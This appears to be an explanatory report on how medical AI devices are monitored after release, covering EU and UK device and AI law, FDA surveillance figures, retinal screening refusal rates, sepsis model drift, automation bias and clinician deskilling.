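On November 18, 2026, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or budget. Separately, ECRI has extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports.

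The reporting network can only collect problems that someone notices. The FDA project could also find missed bleeds, but only if its hospitals supply confirmed diagnoses.

### European device law and its idea of a fault

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since 2021 and covers software as well as hardware. It requires devices to have means to eliminate the risk from a single fault or reduce it as far as possible. A device that delivers a drug must also prevent or indicate dangerous errors in the amount delivered. An insulin pump sold in the EU must therefore have some protection against faults, but the manufacturer chooses the form.

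The rule clearly covers a lost sensor signal. It less clearly covers a neural network that works as designed but misses a small bleed with high confidence, because no component has failed. Manufacturers must still consider wrong outputs in their risk analysis, but they could address them with a warning in the manual instead of a runtime monitor.

The MDR also requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device's performance and safety throughout its life. They must report serious incidents, and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The second requirement comes close to requiring a drift test, but it counts only incidents that somebody noticed, so the count won't rise if a model slowly begins to miss more cases and no one notices.

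### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that these include AI that is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device, which leaves out the lowest-risk products. (IVDs are diagnostic tests on samples such as blood.)

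Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that staff be able to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard an output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The designer of an insulin pump has to work out what a safe state is, because it can't simply mean delivering no insulin.

The article does not require the software to detect its own errors. A manufacturer could try to comply by showing staff enough information to spot them, but that approach is much weaker for a closed product that displays only "bleed" or "no bleed".

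Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". This is broader than the Medical Device Regulation's rule on faults because it also covers wrong answers from a working model. Developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require a backup. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

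Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the company to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout the system's life. This population-level monitoring would not stop a wrong output from reaching an individual patient. Companies may build it into the surveillance they already do under device law.

Hospitals must monitor the system as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the company and the authorities. Companies and hospitals must keep automatically recorded logs for at least six months.

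### Why the duties start in 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in medical devices, it moved the start date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain the articles on oversight, robustness and hospitals' duties.

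Most of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2026, but for medical devices the monitoring duty in Article 72 should in practice start in 2028. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that puts medical devices in that group is postponed until then. In the meantime, device makers have the MDR's surveillance duties.

The standards may still be late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others were unfinished. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard for robustness, each company and its assessor have to decide how resilient a system must be.

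Device makers had asked for more than a delay. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade body wanted all AI duties for medical technology to be imposed through device law, but medical devices did not get the exemption that industrial AI did. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) argues that device law already has the structure to address many of the risks and needs only targeted guidance.

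That argument is fairly strong for monitoring after sale, where the two laws require much the same work. It is weaker for oversight and robustness, because the MDR has no general equivalent of the AI Act's stop function and its rule on faults may not cover errors that a model makes with high confidence. Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission can limit an AI Act duty where device law protects patients equally well, so medical AI could still end up with fewer duties.

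The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, but not if it only improves performance or convenience. Adding an AI monitor to a conventional infusion pump could therefore bring the pump under the high-risk rules, while adding a simple fixed limit on the dose would not. Some companies may therefore choose the fixed limit, which will sometimes be the better safeguard.

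### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still bases its device rules on older European law, which has nearly the same requirement to reduce the risk from a single fault. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stronger duties to plan surveillance, look for trends and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). These duties apply to medical devices in general. Like the MDR, they require a company to track its product once it is in use, but they do not require a built-in monitor that checks each case.

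In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators use real products to work through problems specific to AI. One of the first products was FAMOS, the service that monitors chest X-ray software. A rule on how long to keep monitoring data, like the EU's six-month rule for logs, could have saved the results that FAMOS researchers lost when the platform deleted raw data.

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, EU and US all spent 2026 shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. He expects patients and developers to benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. US and UK regulators are still developing suitable rules for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

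### How much monitoring takes place

The figure that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan comes from a review by Muralidharan and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2024), which Dolin and colleagues cite. The reviewers read the public approval documents of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. In 9% of cases, or about 62 devices, the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, which is narrower than a surveillance plan.

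The true share of devices with some monitoring could be higher, because companies may monitor their products without saying so in a public summary, or lower, because they may never finish the studies promised at approval. The figure is good evidence that the FDA seldom made such studies a visible part of approval, but it doesn't show how many hospitals or vendors check their tools today.

Evidence of benefit to patients is even scarcer. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. For most devices, nobody has yet shown that patients do better, so monitoring after release has to do more than confirm earlier results.

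Few problems reach the official records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of adverse events and that companies had recalled 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. These low rates are weak evidence of safety, because a missed diagnosis is harder to recognise as a device problem than a cracked tube. AI devices may still be safer, since many only advise a doctor.

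There is little published research on live monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and found 18 relevant studies, only some of which followed a system in routine use. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and radiology was overrepresented. The review left out company documents and regulators' databases, so it may have missed unpublished monitoring by hospitals and vendors.

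The better programmes in the review combined several sources of information. One had consultants reread cases, tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of missed findings and compared software versions. Another recorded technical failures, users' complaints and scans that never reached the AI. No study tested whether one monitoring method leads to better outcomes than another. Regulators can therefore justify requiring monitoring more easily than they can justify requiring a particular method.

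### Vendor, hospital or independent body

European law gives the vendor the main duty to monitor the model because the vendor knows it, can repair it and may have data from hundreds of hospitals. But the vendor has a commercial interest in finding its product sound, and it often can't see what happened to the patient.

A hospital has its patients' diagnoses, knows when it replaced a scanner, and can stop using the tool the same day, but it has limited capacity to monitor it. El Arab and colleagues report that hospitals differ widely in how they monitor AI, and that obstacles include staff shortages, difficult contracts and unlinked data. A small rural hospital may be unable to meet a duty that a university hospital can, which would leave its patients with less protection.

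Even when a clinician reviews every output, someone has to audit the clinician's reviews as well as the software. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, points out that a hospital can require a doctor to look at each X-ray without knowing how often a brief glance catches a serious error.

An independent body such as ECRI has no product to sell and can pool data from many hospitals, which reveals a drop in performance much sooner. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of bleeds the AI finds takes about 250 confirmed bleeds. A hospital that scans 5,000 heads a year, with bleeds in 5% of them, needs a year to collect that many, while twenty such hospitals together need about 18 days.

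Pooling the data works if a faulty software update affects all 20 hospitals. But if only one hospital's detector gets worse, for example because of a new scanner, the pooled figure falls from 90% to 89.75%. Detecting that change would take about 90,000 bleeds, or 18 years of data from all 20 hospitals. Analyzing each hospital separately would avoid the dilution but would again take about a year.

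Central monitoring is best at finding faults in the product, while local monitoring is needed to find faults in how one hospital uses it. A local check can also find a problem sooner if it looks at the likely cause, such as image quality in the week after a scanner change, instead of waiting for enough missed bleeds to show a problem.

A sensible division of responsibility would have the vendor supply logs and repair the model, an independent body compare hospitals, and each hospital check its own data and keep the power to stop using the model. Most of this could go into purchase contracts without new laws. Deciding who pays is harder, because confirming diagnoses takes radiologists' time. If each hospital must pay for its own confirmed diagnoses, hospitals with the fewest radiologists will do the least checking.

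## What the cases share, and how fixed images differ from changing patients

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, but early treatment can prevent the most severe damage. Many health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Autonomous software can now read the photographs and decide who needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor checking each answer.

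Eye screening is close to a static domain, because the software assesses each photograph once and its answer cannot change the photograph. But an insulin pump's dose changes the next glucose reading, and a sepsis alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis.

### Refusing an unreadable photograph

Cataracts, small pupils and poor camera technique can make a retinal photograph unreadable, so screening software checks for image quality as well as disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in Navarre, Spain, that uses three neural networks. The first picks out the standard views of each eye, the second checks that at least 80% of the back of the eye is visible in the central view, and the third looks for disease. The system proposes a referral if it finds more than mild disease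 or can't read the central photograph. It looks for disease even in poor photographs, because one visible bleed justifies a referral even if the rest of the image is blurred.

In Navarre, family doctors make the final decision, whereas IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, gives its result without a doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics to test IDx-DR. The system obtained usable images from 96.1% of them. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

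At those rates, the system would refuse 39 of every 1,000 patients. About 229 of the remaining 961 would have more than mild disease, and the system would miss about 29 of them. Like the anomaly detectors described earlier, the image check cannot catch those misses, because the photographs are readable.

Conditions in ordinary clinics can be harder than in a trial. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's screening system. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system struggled with low-quality photographs and slow internet connections. It could give a result in ten minutes, while the usual route took up to ten weeks. When the system refused to give a result, the patient lost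 that advantage because someone else still had to look at the eye.

Google's system later did well in Thailand's national programme. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 95.5% of the system's negative results were correct, compared with 92.4% for the retina specialists who read the same patients' images.

### Refusal rates and missed appointments

*AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that software at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, could not complete the examination for 13 of 202 patients (6.4%). The clinic referred all 13 and 42 patients in whom the software found disease, so nearly a quarter of its referrals came from failed examinations.

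Other programmes refuse far more. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) compared six studies of whether referred patients attended their appointments.

| Study setting | Unreadable images | Attended after AI screening | Attended in comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people, US | 0% | 64% | 22% | 6 months |
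| Adults in primary care, US | 29% | 55% | 19% | 12 months |
| Adults referred to a university eye institute, US | 35% | 36% | 12% | 90 days |
| Thailand | 58% | 89% | 71% or 77% | Not specified |
| Rwanda | Excluded | 52% | 40% | 12 months |
| China | Excluded | 78% | 58% | 2 weeks |

*The review gives two figures for the Thai comparison group.*

Attendance was higher after AI screening in all six studies, but the software may not explain the whole increase. Some programmes also phoned patients or sent reminders, and two compared AI screening with sending every patient with diabetes to a specialist. The Rwandan trial is the most informative about speed, because AI graded everyone's photographs and only the timing of the result differed. Giving the result immediately raised attendance by 12 percentage points.

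These figures cover all referrals, and patients with an unreadable photograph may be less likely to attend because nobody has told them they have a disease. In *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026) studied 3,121 examinations in Pennsylvania that led to a recommended eye appointment. Ophthalmologists, not AI, graded the images. Patients attended within six months after 28.2% of examinations with unreadable or missing images and 33.0% of those with readable ones. The difference could be due to chance, and the records may have missed some visits to outside clinics.

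If 28.2% of refused patients attend their referral appointments, a programme that refuses 6.4% of 1,000 patients leaves about 46 without an examination, while one that refuses 35% leaves about 251. Retaking the photograph during the same visit, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, avoids many missed appointments. When a referral is unavoidable, prompt contact may help. In Pennsylvania, 38% of patients attended if staff reached them on the same or next day, compared with 22% when no contact was recorded.

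An image check can also be too strict or too lenient. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports the opposite problem in India. Human graders could not read the images of 50 out of 686 eyes, but the AI accepted 46 of those 50. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that the photographs are good or that the check rarely catches bad ones. A programme can tell which by having people grade a sample of the accepted images.

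### Six differences from a changing patient

| | Eye photograph | Insulin pump | Sepsis alerts | Toothbrushing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Usually weeks or months | Minutes to hours | Hours | Little harm from one missed prompt |
| Is refusing safe? | Yes, if someone examines the patient soon | No, the patient needs insulin | Only if staff look for sepsis themselves | Yes |
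| Does the output alter later data? | Not the stored photograph | Yes, the next glucose readings | Yes, through treatment | Yes, and the algorithm learns from the results |
| When does the true answer arrive? | When an expert grades the photograph | Glucose within minutes, the best dose perhaps never | Days or weeks later | Brushing the same day, the prompt's effect after the trial |
| Do past cases resemble new ones? | Often, until cameras, staff or patients change | Less so after exercise, illness or weight change | Less so when treatment or diseases change | Less so as people tire of prompts |
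| How does normal use resume? | With a new photograph | With a working sensor and a record of all insulin given | After silent testing and approval | After a successful update |

The speed of the disease sets the deadline, even when the data is a fixed image. A brain scan and an eye photograph are both fixed images, but a patient with a brain bleed may need treatment within the hour. The type of data affects how easily someone can check the AI's answer later.

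If the software rejects an eye patient's photograph, the patient is no worse off than before the visit, apart from the delay. But if an insulin pump does not set a dose, the patient gets no insulin, which is itself a treatment decision.

A mistake in eye screening, such as missing disease in one patient, usually doesn't affect the next patient's photograph. But in an insulin pump, the extra insulin from a false reading keeps acting after the sensor recovers, and in the health apps, one person's corrupted records could affect everyone.

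Experts can also regrade an eye photograph years later, but nobody can rerun a patient's night with a different insulin dose to see whether that dose would have been better.

Exchangeability is more plausible when each photograph comes from a different patient and the clinic keeps the same camera. Guan and colleagues say that differences between hospitals can be checked once, by comparing two fixed datasets, whereas changes over time need continuous monitoring. Eye screening needs both kinds of check. The 2025 review cites software that was trained on images from Chinese patients and wrongly flagged more Aboriginal Australian patients than other Australians. A comparison before installation could have revealed this difference.

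Conditions can also change within one programme. In Navarre, the share of examinations that the software judged unreadable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. Pinto and colleagues suspect a link to the pandemic. The share with possible disease stayed fairly steady, so a monitor that tracked only disease findings would have missed the change. The family doctors adapted by trying to read photographs they would once have rejected, which kept the ophthalmologists from being overwhelmed but may have let some disease through.

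The model can change even when its inputs stay the same. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. A hospital that uses a vendor's model can check for such changes by running a fixed set of old cases through it after each update.

Resuming is also simpler with a fixed image, because a new photograph replaces the old one and nobody has to reconstruct what happened in between.

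### Whether the fallback works in time

A fallback can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to hand over + time for the new action to work < time to harm.

Suppose a patient has disease that will permanently damage their sight in 26 weeks. If their photograph is unreadable, the software rejects it within minutes, a specialist sees them ten weeks later, and treatment takes four weeks to work. Treatment therefore works by week 14, 12 weeks before the damage would occur. If the photograph is readable but the software misses the disease, the next chance to detect it may be the following year's screening. With the same waits after that, treatment would not work until week 66, 40 weeks too late.

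Suppose the earlier example patient, whose preset insulin rate is too high, loses the glucose sensor signal. Glucose is 120 mg/dL at midnight and falls by 15 mg/dL an hour, so it reaches 70 mg/dL after 200 minutes. Suppose also that the pump detects the lost signal within five minutes, the patient takes ten minutes to wake and eat sugar, and the sugar takes 15 minutes to work.

| Situation | Detect | Hand over | Take effect | Total | Time to harm |
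|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable photograph | Minutes | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Disease missed in a readable photograph | 52 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 66 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Lost sensor, patient wakes at once | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 30 min | 200 min |
| Lost sensor, patient eats sugar at 3:30 am | 5 min | 205 min | 15 min | 225 min | 200 min |
| Lost sensor, glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 30 min | 25 min |

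*The times are illustrative, and harm from low glucose begins here at 70 mg/dL.*

In the last row, even a patient who wakes immediately is too late, so a louder alarm would not help. The pump would have to reduce insulin before the signal is lost, while readings still show glucose falling.

The deadline also depends on the action. With the slower fall, the patient can eat sugar as late as about 3 am, but would have to turn off the pump by about 1:50 am if the insulin already under the skin takes 90 minutes to wear off.

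Designers should use the slowest plausible handover in this calculation, because the fallback can fail some patients even when the average handover is fast enough. If an eye patient never attends the appointment, the handover is never completed, however quickly the software refused the photograph. The time to harm is usually the least certain number, so a safe design needs a wide margin.

### How treatment hides a model's accuracy

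Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff respond to the alerts, and treatment prevents 10 of the 20 cases. The hospital's records then show sepsis in only 10 of the flagged patients, so 10% of the alerts appear to have been correct when the true figure was 20%.

The more cases treatment prevents, the less accurate the model appears. Suppose it issues 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients who would become septic without treatment. If treatment prevents 10 of those cases, 10% of the alerts appear correct. If it prevents 15, only 5% do. The records also understate the share of cases the model catches. If it missed 10 other patients who became septic, it caught 20 of 30 cases, or 67%. With 10 cases prevented, the records would show 10 of 20, or 50%.

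Recalibrating the model to these records could harm patients. Suppose the model correctly gave each of the 100 patients a 20% risk, and the hospital sends alerts when the risk is above 15%. The rate in the records is 10%, so an engineer recalibrates the model to predict 10% for similar patients. Those patients no longer trigger alerts, staff treat them later, and the 10 cases per 100 that earlier treatment prevented now occur.

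A hospital can measure a model's accuracy in a silent trial, before anyone sees the alerts, but the result becomes outdated. Later, doctors could review a sample of charts and judge whether each patient showed signs of developing sepsis when the alert fired. Their judgement is less certain than an outcome, but treatment given after the alert cannot change what the chart recorded before it. The hold-out group discussed earlier gives stronger evidence.

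In eye screening, a stored photograph still shows the disease after a specialist has treated it, so treatment does not hide the software's accuracy as it does in sepsis. But specialists usually examine only the patients whom the software refers. In the Ontario clinic, the other 147 patients had no independent check, so any disease the software missed would not appear in the results. Grading a random sample of the cleared photographs would reveal such misses, and would be far easier than using a hold-out group of sepsis patients.

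### Early signals when outcomes arrive late

The full results of Kopanitsa's study, described earlier, show how much can go wrong before outcomes arrive.

| What the system predicts | Usual wait for the outcome | AUC before use | AUC after 6 months | Calibration slope before use | Calibration slope after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
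| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

*"After 6 months" covers the whole period from the sixth month on.*

In the first three months, the calibration slope fell by 0.08 on average while the AUC fell by only 0.01. A slope below 1 means the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

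The model that used scans kept its calibration best but lost the most ability to rank patients by risk. Its decline in calibration was most closely associated with changes in which inputs were available. Models that read images may therefore need closer checks of ranking and of scanner settings, though one system is weak evidence for a general rule.

Delayed outcomes matter more when a system makes many predictions. The outpatient system made about 96,000 predictions in 18 to 24 months, or roughly 1,000 a week. If outcomes take eight weeks to become known, the system makes about 8,000 predictions before the hospital can check the first.

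Missing and late inputs increased before or alongside the decline in calibration, so they were an earlier warning sign. For the two acute-care models, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Staff can act on such a finding the same day, for example by repairing a laboratory connection.

Kopanitsa recommends using these signals to start an investigation and the later outcomes to confirm how much performance has fallen. The study gives no thresholds that other hospitals could copy. A model can also fail while its data feed is complete and on time. In spring 2020, for example, the sepsis model could receive a patient's temperature on time even though a fever no longer meant what it had before.

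### The person every fallback needs

Every case in this field eventually relies on a capable person. Working with AI can change that person's judgment and how well they work without it, but designers often treat them as a fixed safeguard.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In the mammography study mentioned earlier, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, a much larger drop than among their experienced colleagues. A newly trained doctor may therefore be a weak fallback when the AI errs. Radiologists may be more careful in ordinary practice than they were in this experiment.

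In routine work in the Navarre programme, family doctors saw the software's proposal before they assessed the photographs. Their agreement with the software rose from 0.20 in 2019, before it was in use, to 0.48 in 2023, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted about 98% of its proposals not to refer a patient.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the software could safely screen alone, partly because the doctors never found sight-threatening disease that it had missed. But the doctors had already seen the software's answer, so if they trusted a wrong "no referral", the miss would not appear in the results. Experts who grade a random sample without seeing the software's answers would provide better evidence.

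Following the software also seems to have helped some patients. One doctor, who assessed 10,543 examinations, accepted only 23% of the software's referral proposals. An ophthalmologist later reviewed 328 rejected proposals for patients whom the doctors had graded as having mild disease, and judged that 93% should have been accepted. The share of screened patients whom an ophthalmologist judged to need an in-person eye examination rose from 3.1% in 2018–2019 to 4.7% in 2022–2023, even though the doctors referred fewer people. Training should teach doctors when the software tends to fail, because general distrust would have left more disease untreated.

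Skill loss is a separate danger because it affects people when the AI is absent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

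Critics doubt that AI caused the whole decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, also below the earlier rate without AI, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' performance without AI, but it does not establish how much skill they lose.

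### When one failure spreads

A hospital may also have too few capable people left when the AI fails. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on 40 interviews, conducted between 2019 and 2021, with 35 people who developed, used or regulated AI in English healthcare. Interviewees worried that hospitals would redesign whole care pathways around one system. For example, a clinic might give patients their scan results within seconds, while they are still in the room, instead of weeks later. If the software then failed or its maker closed, the clinic could not simply switch to another product, and the problem would spread to every later step.

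Suppose an eye clinic photographs 40 patients a day and has enough staff to grade 15 by hand. If the software fails for ten working days, 250 photographs go ungraded. After the software returns, the staff would need about 17 more working days to clear the backlog by hand. Patients with serious disease would wait alongside healthy ones unless the clinic could pick out the urgent cases.

Some people Macrae interviewed feared that hospitals would not keep staff who could do the work without AI. Others were concerned about weak supervision. One technology developer considered the risks minimal because people would supervise the AI, but clinicians said that parts of medicine have no reliable process for catching errors. Another developer warned against sending only low-confidence cases to a person, since a neural network can be "highly confident *and* wrong". The interviews record what experienced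 people expected to go wrong but don't measure how often it does, and most took place before language models entered clinics.

Macrae argues for giving each AI a narrow, auditable function and keeping simpler ways to do the work, which takes staff time. In Navarre, for example, the programme screened 22,962 patients between July 2020 and December 2023, or about 126 a week. Pinto and colleagues calculate that letting the software do the first screening alone would cut the number of examination views from 26,318 to 6,125. If family doctors still graded a random 5% of the roughly 16,800 examinations that the software cleared, they would add only about 840 views.

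That audit would be affordable and could reveal frequent errors. But if four doctors shared the work, each would do little more than one examination per week. This is probably too little practice to maintain their skills, and far too little to prepare them to take over all 126 examinations if the software failed.
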